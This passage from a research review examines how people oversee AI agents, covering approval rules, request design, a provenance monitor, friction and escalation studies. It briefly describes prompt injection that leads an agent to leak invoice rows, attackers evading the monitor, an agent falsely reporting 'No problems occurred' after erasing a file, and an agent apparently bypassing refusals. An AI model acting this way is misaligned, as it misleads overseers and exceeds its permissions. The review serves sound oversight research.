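| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The reviewer had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so the second difference also depends on how people answered requests, not on the reviewer's ability to block actions.

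Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 people who joined before that, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

The rules offered little protection, mainly because most of them left participants to decide when the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

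The high approval rate in this group may partly reflect which actions led to requests, since an action did so only if the participant had chosen "ask me first". Those most worried about their private messages may have chosen "never" and so had no requests to refuse. That could raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall, because the total includes actions blocked by "never". Participants may have looked at requests less critically because they felt their rules already protected them, or for some other reason. Yan did not ask them why they approved the requests.

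People had good reason to avoid firm rules because the categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass the user had not requested. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions but also 11 that the user's tasks required. However, 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask me first" for the private-information category, where both actions were unrequested. If everyone had chosen "never" for that category, the rules would have blocked 36 more unrequested actions and no required ones. The group's blocking rate would then have risen to about 54%, still below the rate for people who decided on every action.

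Participants did not know what the assistant would propose, so wanting to decide later was reasonable. But they did not always keep to their earlier views. Before the task, they had said whether an assistant should ever do certain things, such as buying an extra that nobody had requested. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never", chose "ask me first" as the rule, and later received a request for that kind of action. The participant approved it in 24 of these cases. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons after seeing the details.

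People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking users how satisfied they were would not have revealed the weaker protection. Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests that an "ask me first" rule will produce, and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a particular person. The experiment did not test either idea.

Real software might also apply the rules less reliably. Yan assigned the 18 actions to categories by hand, but a working system would need a program to do it. In a separate test, Yan's program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

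### Which defaults have been tested on overseers?

Yan tested the timing of decisions more than the effect of defaults. No rule was preselected and people had to answer every request, so the experiment can't show what they would have done if "never" had already been ticked. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimate suggests that more of them would have kept it, especially since few chose it on their own. But that estimate comes from students' answers to hypothetical questions about investments, jobs and cars.

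Li and colleagues tested how far one approval should extend, but not whether limiting it led people to refuse harmful actions more often. Anthropic's figures show that many users leave approval mode, but not how many are harmed as a result.

None of the agent experiments described so far tested the default alone by changing only what happened when the overseer didn't respond. Requiring approval clearly protects an overseer who is away from the screen, as long as the software enforces it. The idea that a default also changes the judgement of someone who is paying attention rests on research into organ donation, saving and vaccination. People in those studies usually made one decision and had no agent waiting for an answer, so the findings are least certain to apply to an overseer who has already answered fifty requests that day.

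## What should an approval request show?

An approval request from a coding agent usually shows the command the agent wants to run and asks for a yes or no. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes this format, in which the request shows what the agent is about to do and then the user's options.

The command in an approval request may tell the overseer little about what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a request that the coding agent Codex made after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The request showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. One of the answers the user could choose would also have given Codex lasting permission to use "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any file the user can edit.

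Short commands, like the earlier "python3 setup.py" request, can hide even more. In another of the paper's examples, an agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command for building a program. A malicious outside package uses the build to read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings.

Reading a request such as "Cargo build" carefully would not help much, because it names no file and its title is accurate. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed practitioners about what they look at in a request, and 31.8% said they check which file it names, while 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

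### A permitted file for a permitted person

An action can also be harmful because of what the agent did earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads and follows instructions that an attacker planted in a supplier's note. It copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

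The user has allowed the agent to send files and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But if the user says yes, the auditor will receive the rows the user had forbidden the agent to send. The paper calls this a cumulative violation, because an overseer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. If the agent had asked to send the file to a forbidden recipient, the overseer could have spotted the problem from the request alone.

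### Four versions of the same request

The paper also reports an experiment that compared four designs for presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers using each design. Each of the 80 volunteers decided on requests for six harmful and six harmless actions, which gave 960 decisions in all. The actions involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

The plain request gave a short description of the action. The exact-action design added the details of the tool call, such as the file and recipient. The full log also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order. The consequence design contained the same facts as the log, but it quoted the user's limits at the top, highlighted the relevant steps, and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoices, it included the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and a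 note that the auditor would receive it, but no judgement on whether this broke the user's rule.

| | Plain request | Exact action | Full log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
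| Reported workload (0–100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The values of d' and c come from applying the signal detection formulas to each group's pooled decisions. They are approximate because pooling ignores differences between people. The rise in d' means participants became better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and the fall in c means they became more willing to refuse.

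Participants' better ability to tell harmful actions from safe ones would, on its own, have prevented many unsafe approvals without causing more needless refusals. With a d' (a measure of this ability) of 1.77 and the original false refusal rate of 8.3%, they would have approved about 35% of the harmful actions, compared with 55% for the plain request. The actual approval rate fell further, to 24.2%, as the false refusal rate rose to 14.2%.

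Harmful requests are rarer in ordinary use than in the experiment, so the consequence statement would cause more needless refusals and take more time for each harm it prevented. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and overseers behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the plain request with the consequence statement would prevent about three more harms. It would also cause about 58 more needless refusals and, if the median times are typical, take nearly five more hours. That could be worthwhile for payments or messages to outsiders, but probably not for every file an agent opens.

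Overseers might not behave the same way. Half of the actions in the experiment were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They were also unpaid, had no work of their own waiting on the agent, and answered only 12 requests after two for practice. The paper does not mention random assignment to the designs, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis (publicly commit to it before collecting the data).

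The advantage of the consequence statement over the log is uncertain. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful actions with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the unsafe approval rate was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, but the 95% credible interval ranges from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the statement may have made no difference. The evidence that it saved time compared with the log is slightly stronger. The estimated saving was 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

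Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 with the plain request to 39 with the full log, and reorganising the same facts removed another ten. But the log added both the user's limits and the agent's history, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If quoting the limits caused most of the first drop, designers could get much of the benefit from one extra line of text.

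The statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with either design. The paper suggests that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

### Where the statement comes from

A false statement would be worse than none, so the paper's design gets its facts from a separate program, the monitor, and ignores the agent's descriptions of its own work. The monitor records each tool call as the agent makes it, including the files involved and the result. It also keeps track of every file's ancestry. When the agent creates a file after reading others, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

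ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

The new file's ancestry includes at least everything in the ancestry of its inputs. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it.

In the invoice case, the monitor examines both the file's ancestry and how the agent derived it, because even a harmless file of totals is computed from the raw rows. It compares the result with the user's limits, then classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if its records are incomplete.

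In a test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It flagged five of 120 harmless actions and classified two as unknown. It caught 95.0% of violations evident from the request and 86.2% of cumulative ones. Without the links between files, the rate for cumulative violations fell to 60.0%, and without any memory of earlier steps it fell to 20.0%. The actions were variants of only 24 pairs of scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 240 independent cases would.

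The share of cumulative violations the monitor caught fell to 75.0% when attackers adapted their methods to evade it, and to 63.8% when it had only partial records of what the tools did, as is the case with many real tools.

The monitor can also block actions without requesting approval. In a test with two small open-weight models as agents, it blocked both violations and unknowns. With blocking, the number of runs in which the agent carried out harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

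However, the volunteers saw only correct statements. In real use, the monitor will sometimes miss a violation, and the overseer will see a well-organised request that leaves out the danger. The paper calls for an experiment that tests whether people notice deliberately wrong statements.

### Faster checking and false confidence

Three earlier experiments suggest why wrong statements could be a problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

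The researchers began with the agent's ordinary trace, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

In the second experiment, participants judged finished answers with three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these rates are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make a process look sensible even when one step contains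 a mistake.

The final experiment tested an improved checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

The new display helped participants find wrong answers faster, but it did not help them find more. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Their overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two decisions out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra mistakes with the ordinary trace were correct answers they had rejected.

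Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the ordinary trace. With so few people, both the time saved and the rise in confidence are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

The researchers suspect the green ticks next to requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the ticks from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a tick. In the consequence-statement experiment, confidence matched accuracy better as the requests became more informative. But those requests gave no verdict and their facts were always right, and either difference could explain the better result.

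### Designing the request

Applied to the invoices, these findings suggest a request along the following lines:

| Part of the request | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| The user's limit, in the user's own words | "Summary totals only" |
| The exact action | Send report.csv to the external auditor |
| The consequence | The auditor would receive rows copied from supplier invoices |
| The evidence | Links to the recorded steps, including the one in which the agent selected the raw rows |

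An approval request can quote a user's limit only if the user has stated one. People overseeing Magentic-UI often hadn't stated any, and some changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results. Listing the agent's assumptions can partly make up for this. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. In the later experiments, participants liked seeing the assumptions listed, but the list did not measurably improve their accuracy.

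The action that runs must be exactly the one shown in the approval request. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment after the overseer approves, the software should ask again. The monitor's design does this by tying each approval to the details the overseer reviewed.

Plain language helps people understand an action, but it isn't enough. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions and still approved many actions the user had not requested. A description such as "send the report to the auditor" is clear but leaves out which rows of data the report contains.

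Some products explain a request only if the user asks. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that pressing Ctrl+E on some requests brings up an explanation of the command and its risk. This keeps routine requests short, but a user who suspects nothing has no reason to press the keys. An approval request should therefore show the action's consequence from the start and let the user click to see supporting details.

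A long history also needs organisation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping an agent's actions under the user's goals instead of listing them in time order. The consequence statement had slightly better results than the log, which is consistent with this recommendation, but the results are too uncertain to confirm it.

The case for keeping the agent's own account out of the evidence is stronger. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Short reports have to omit most actions, but these reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. An overseer who relies on the report may therefore learn what the agent planned rather than what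 it did. The researchers could not measure how often reports were false, because their automated method for judging this failed a check against human labels.

Agents' accounts of their actions can be false. In one incident in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

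Software can sometimes show a command's real effect instead of predicting it. YoloFS, a file system built for the study of file damage, lets an agent's commands run but holds back the changes until the user has reviewed them. The review lists the files the agent modified, deleted or renamed, so if a malicious build script changed the user's settings, that change would appear in the list. This doesn't work for reading a secret, so YoloFS asks first and names the file, whatever command the agent used to reach it. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, changes remained for a user to reject, but the results don't show whether a real user would have done so.

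Even a well-designed request can't help if the agent never shows it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". Most research has focused on reducing the number of requests. Of the 21 proposed permission systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, only three relied on the user to decide whether individual actions were acceptable. This may be one reason researchers have tested so few request designs on people.

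The answers an approval request offers matter as well as the information it shows. Several people overseeing Magentic-UI wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting an action, and Claude Code lets users add a comment when they refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. One practitioner interviewed for the paper had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The practitioner believed it had found a way around the refusals.

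## Do delays, forced reasoning and test prompts make approvers more careful?

Overseers can approve a request without reading it, even when it shows everything they need to know. Designers can respond by adding friction, which is a deliberate step, delay or question that makes approving slower or more effortful. They can lock the approve button for a few seconds, or require overseers to type something or give a reason before approving. The software can also ask for the overseer's own judgement before showing the machine's, or mix fake harmful requests in with the real ones to keep people alert.

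### Why people stop reading

People pay less attention to a message the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people dismiss the same pop-up repeatedly and then changed its text. Heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third.

Habituation can also spread from one message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike. If an agent uses the same dialog box to ask for permission to open a file and to delete a database, people may treat both requests as routine.

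Something similar may happen to people who review agents' code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes they reviewed had not become smaller, and approval of code written by humans fell over the same period. But reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, so the rise could be partly justified.

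People do not ignore every warning, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined over 25 million real browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, and fewer than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings. Firefox required more clicks to continue, but it also worded its warnings differently and remembered the sites a user had accepted, so the extra clicks may not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of insecure-connection warnings, but the study they cite is about security analysts' alarms.

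Changing how a warning looks can slow habituation. Campus Technology's *Research* (2018) describes two experiments by Anthony Vance and colleagues. In one, people installed three phone apps a day for 15 days. Slight changes to how the permission warnings looked kept people's attention better, although attention alone doesn't guarantee a correct refusal.

According to The Register (2016), about 90% of people dismissed messages that interrupted them in the middle of something, and the researchers recommended showing messages between tasks. An agent could hold non-urgent requests until the overseer finishes a task, though it would then wait longer for an answer.

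### Delays and retyping

The most informative experiments on delays are in *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013). The researchers paid people to review online games, one of which seemed to need new software. An installation box named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". The 2,277 people who reached this box did not know the experiment was about security.

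Some boxes highlighted the publisher's name, and some of these also locked the install button for five seconds. Another version made people retype the name. People could always cancel immediately, so the friction affected only approval. The last two columns below apply the signal detection formulas to each group's pooled answers:

| Installation box | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Microsoft" | Sensitivity (d') | Threshold (c) |
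|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Extra pop-up asking people to check the publisher | 55% | 68% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Moving highlight | 43% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Moving highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 60% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 32% | 60% | 0.7 | −0.1 |

With the ordinary box, people could barely tell the two publishers apart. The highlight helped them do so without making them wait. Adding the delay left this ability almost unchanged but made people more likely to refuse either program. Each percentage is based on only about 90 people, so the delay may have had a small effect on people's ability to tell the publishers apart that the experiment could not detect.

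A second experiment, with 573 people, suggests that a longer delay can discourage approval of both harmless and dangerous requests. A game asked for permission to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer. With the ordinary box, 57% granted the harmless permission and 51% the dangerous one. With a highlight and a ten-second delay, these rates fell to 24% and 19%. Sensitivity was about 0.2 with either box. These groups were small, but Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that the extra five seconds did not seem worthwhile.

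Retyping the publisher's name made people more likely to notice it, but did not always stop them from installing the suspicious program. Of the 31 people who installed it after retyping the name, 23 could pick out the misspelled version afterwards, compared with 9 of the 53 who installed it after seeing the ordinary box. Some people who had noticed the odd name said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

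In a third experiment, people spent several minutes clicking "yes" in identical boxes before the text changed to tell them to click "no". The first time the new instruction appeared, 14% followed it with the ordinary box, compared with 59% with a highlight and delay and 73% with retyping. Tedious boxes gave people an extra reason to look for a way to avoid them, which may have exaggerated the benefit. *Harder to Ignore?* later replicated the work and found that people got used to some of the designs, but not to the two that made them interact with the text.

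### Hard stops in hospitals

Hospital ordering software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published two randomized trials of stronger alerts, both involving the blood thinner warfarin. In the first, doctors who ordered warfarin together with certain painkillers had to respond to the alert before continuing. This requirement had no detectable benefit. Doctors dropped the order after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of ordinary alerts, which required no response.

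The second trial used a near "hard stop", which blocked doctors from ordering warfarin together with a particular antibiotic except in limited circumstances. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

A hard stop can work even if nobody thinks more carefully, because it takes away the option to continue. The four delayed treatments show the danger of removing that option when the software cannot recognise an exception. Likewise, if an agent needs to shut down a failing server, a ten-minute block might do more harm than a mistaken approval.

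### Having to give a reason

Written reasons worked better in a classroom experiment, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). University students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from a language model. The researchers had deliberately made four of them bad, for example by citing invented references or recommending irrelevant data. 65 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

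Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their sensitivity was about 1.3, compared with 0.5, so they were better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more inclined to refuse.

The students' reasons were often poor. Some defended flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Students may have benefited more from slowing down, or from expecting to explain themselves, than from writing the reasons. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Each student did the exercise only once, so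 Tao and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit would last over dozens of decisions.

An experiment with a chatbot found no such benefit. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot whose replies were sometimes manipulative. In one case, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked and warned them when a separate program detected manipulation.

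Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations when they saw no warning, 53.7% when they could dismiss the warning, and 63.0% when they had to write a reply to it before continuing. The last figure was not significantly different from either of the others, although the researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would work best. The warning had already pointed out the problem, so writing about it may have only interrupted participants. Tao's students, by contrast, saw only a general note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, so they had to find the flaws themselves.

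### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick, habitual decision and push people to think it through. In the standard experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered advice that was right three-quarters of the time.

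Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three versions of cognitive forcing: they chose first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to request it. When the advice about which ingredient to remove was wrong, participants who saw it immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with cognitive forcing. The three versions did not differ significantly.

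With forcing, the share who picked the right ingredient despite bad advice rose from 8% to 27%. People without any AI got 49% on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, however, accuracy barely changed (57% with forcing and 56% without). These averages imply that forcing made people about five percentage points less accurate when the advice was right, although the difference could be due to chance.

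Forcing also seems to help some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the complete task, which included finding the best replacement. Those who enjoy it less improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a later experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

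*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to supervising an agent. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's step-by-step plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. In three of the five tasks, the plan contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

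No version of the questions made people significantly less likely to accept faulty plans than asking no questions. People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest, significantly fewer than those who considered changes to a step. The paper's summary says the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which readers could easily mistake for a proven improvement over asking no questions.

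The accuracy results are also confusing. In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate, but after statistical adjustment it was the least accurate, and significantly worse than the group with no questions. The adjustment exactly reverses the order of all four groups, and also reverses the comparison between tasks with and without errors. The adjusted analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers. If so, the assumptions questions did improve accuracy. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

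### Planting harmful requests

Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of guns or bombs into images of real bags, then display a message that the threat was fake. One reason to do this is that people often miss things they rarely encounter. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

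In later experiments, the main effect of making targets rare was that people required stronger evidence before reporting one. They missed fewer targets after short bursts in which targets were frequent and they got feedback on each answer. Planted test requests might similarly help an agent's overseer miss fewer harmful requests, but an overseer who required less evidence would also refuse more harmless ones.

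If one request in 200 is harmful, a designer would have to add nine or ten fake harmful requests to raise the combined share of real and fake ones to about 5%. Answering the fakes at ten seconds each would take just over a minute and a half. The fakes would have to do nothing if approved, and the overseer would need to learn straight away which ones they had missed. Even then, an overseer who knows about the tests may approve a real harmful request because they assume it is fake.

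Feedback does not always help much. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month trial in which a large healthcare organisation sent ten fake phishing emails to over 19,500 employees. The failure rate on later tests was only 1.7 percentage points lower among employees who received training after falling for an email than among those who received no training.

Anthropic planted only one dangerous command in each tester's session, so its results cannot show whether regular tests with feedback would have made testers refuse more often. Employers could still use planted commands to measure how often overseers refuse harmful requests.

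### What a ten-second delay costs

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and the software locks the approve button for ten seconds each time. An overseer who would otherwise have answered instantly spends about 33 minutes waiting. Locking the button only for the five riskiest requests reduces the wait to 50 seconds.

Now suppose that a delay lowers the chance of approving a harmful request by 30 percentage points, about the difference between the ordinary box and the highlighted, delayed one in the "Miicr0s0ft" experiment. That is generous, since the highlight probably deserves much of the credit. Suppose also that the harmful request is among the five riskiest on 80% of days:

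| Delayed requests | Time lost per day | Harms prevented per day | Time lost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 33 minutes | 0.30 | 111 minutes |
| The 5 riskiest | 50 seconds | 0.24 | 3.5 minutes |

Delaying only the riskiest requests keeps most of the benefit of delaying every request and takes a fortieth of the time. That benefit depends on the software identifying the riskiest requests correctly. If it ranked the harmful request among the top five for risk on only one day in ten, the targeted delay would prevent very little harm.

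The 33 minutes is also an upper limit, because a locked button doesn't delay someone who is still reading. Volunteers who saw plain requests in the invoice experiment took a median of 16 seconds, so a ten-second lock would not have slowed most of them. The lock mainly affects people who click at once. Designers want to slow these people down, but some of them will spend the ten seconds looking at something else.

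Checking an agent's work partway through a task can save time, because the user can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people finished tasks 13.5% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks.

### How friction can discourage refusal

Friction on every request gives overseers a reason to turn requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says that users who let agents act without asking do so to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. A delay that makes people 30 percentage points less likely to approve a harmful request has no effect once they no longer see requests.

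Friction can also make the safe answer harder to give. Let C be the cost of refusing and L the loss from a harmful action, as before, and suppose that writing a reason costs R when the overseer refuses and A when the overseer approves. Refusing is then the better choice for the overseer when the probability of harm, p, satisfies

p > (C + R − A) / L

If refusing takes an overseer two minutes and the harmful action would make them lose 100, then with no reasons required, refusing saves time on average when the chance of harm is above 2%. Requiring a one-minute reason only for refusals raises this threshold to 3%, and requiring one only for approvals lowers it to 1%. Requiring a reason for both keeps it at 2%, although every decision takes a minute longer. Tao's students had to explain both answers, which may be why they rejected more bad suggestions without rejecting more good ones.

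A form that asks "Why are you refusing?" therefore works against its purpose, even if the designer only wants to help the agent find another way. The software can stop the action first and let the overseer comment later.

### When friction is worth using

Friction has most clearly increased correct refusals when it directed people to something they could recognise as wrong, such as a misspelled publisher or a bad suggestion. The evidence for delays alone is weaker. A delay can't help overseers who lack the knowledge to judge a command, who are shown a request that omits the important fact, or who run the wrong checks, as many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

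These experiments covered installation boxes, drug orders, writing suggestions and written plans. None tested delays or demands for reasons on a working agent's approval requests over a long session, which is the evidence designers most need. For now, the best-supported design is to add friction only to a few dangerous actions, make those requests look different from routine ones, and have the overseer interact with the detail that matters. For example, the overseer might have to type a customer database's name to let an agent delete it, but need only one click to refuse.

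## Does it help when the agent asks for a human?

Friction works best on a few dangerous actions, so something has to identify those actions. One way is escalation, in which an agent or a monitoring program hands selected decisions to a human and the agent does the rest of its work alone.

Suppose an online shop's agent is helping a customer with a refund. The agent could call a human worker because it can't tell which of two orders the customer means. A separate monitoring program could read the conversation and call the worker because the customer is getting angry. Or a model trained on the worker's past behaviour could predict that this worker would want to step in before a large refund. Any of these triggers can miss a case that needs a worker (a missed escalation) or call a worker unnecessarily (over-asking).

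### When the agent is unsure

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an uncertain agent should ask. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, W the cost of a wrong action, and A the cost of the human's time. Acting costs (1 − p)W on average and asking costs A, so the agent should ask when

p < 1 − A / W

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. This is the same rule the overseer uses to decide when to stop an agent.

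The rule assumes that the human always decides correctly. If the overseer catches only a share h of the agent's mistakes, asking prevents less harm, and the threshold becomes 1 − A/(hW). For an overseer who catches half of the mistakes, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. Asking an inattentive overseer is therefore less useful, even if the agent chooses its questions well.

The agent also needs a realistic estimate of p, its chance of being right. If it overestimates p by ten percentage points, it will ask for a human only when p is actually below 65%.

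DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. The models predicted each decision and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. A note with each case gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. The researchers estimated how high this accuracy had to be before each model would escalate only half the time. It was about 55% for two of the models and 91% or more for four others. Neither size nor maker predicted the figure, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 percentage points apart. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how often its agent asks for help.

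Without the note on their accuracy, the models' choices implied that they overestimated it in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. When the researchers stated the relative costs and let the models reason at greater length, the share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 62.0% to 78.8% for one model and from 64.7% to 87.1% for another. Training one model to calculate the costs raised its share to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on, but the note gave it the accuracy, so it mostly had to do the arithmetic. Without the note, which a working agent rarely gets, the trained model made up accuracy figures and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

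*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test. It contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five planted gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that does not define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, which supplies the missing fact if the question is about a planted gap and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

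| Model | Database gaps found | Database questions relevant | Programming gaps found | Programming questions relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The models missed many gaps in the information and asked many irrelevant questions. When given all the information, they solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 1% to 39% when they had to ask for it.

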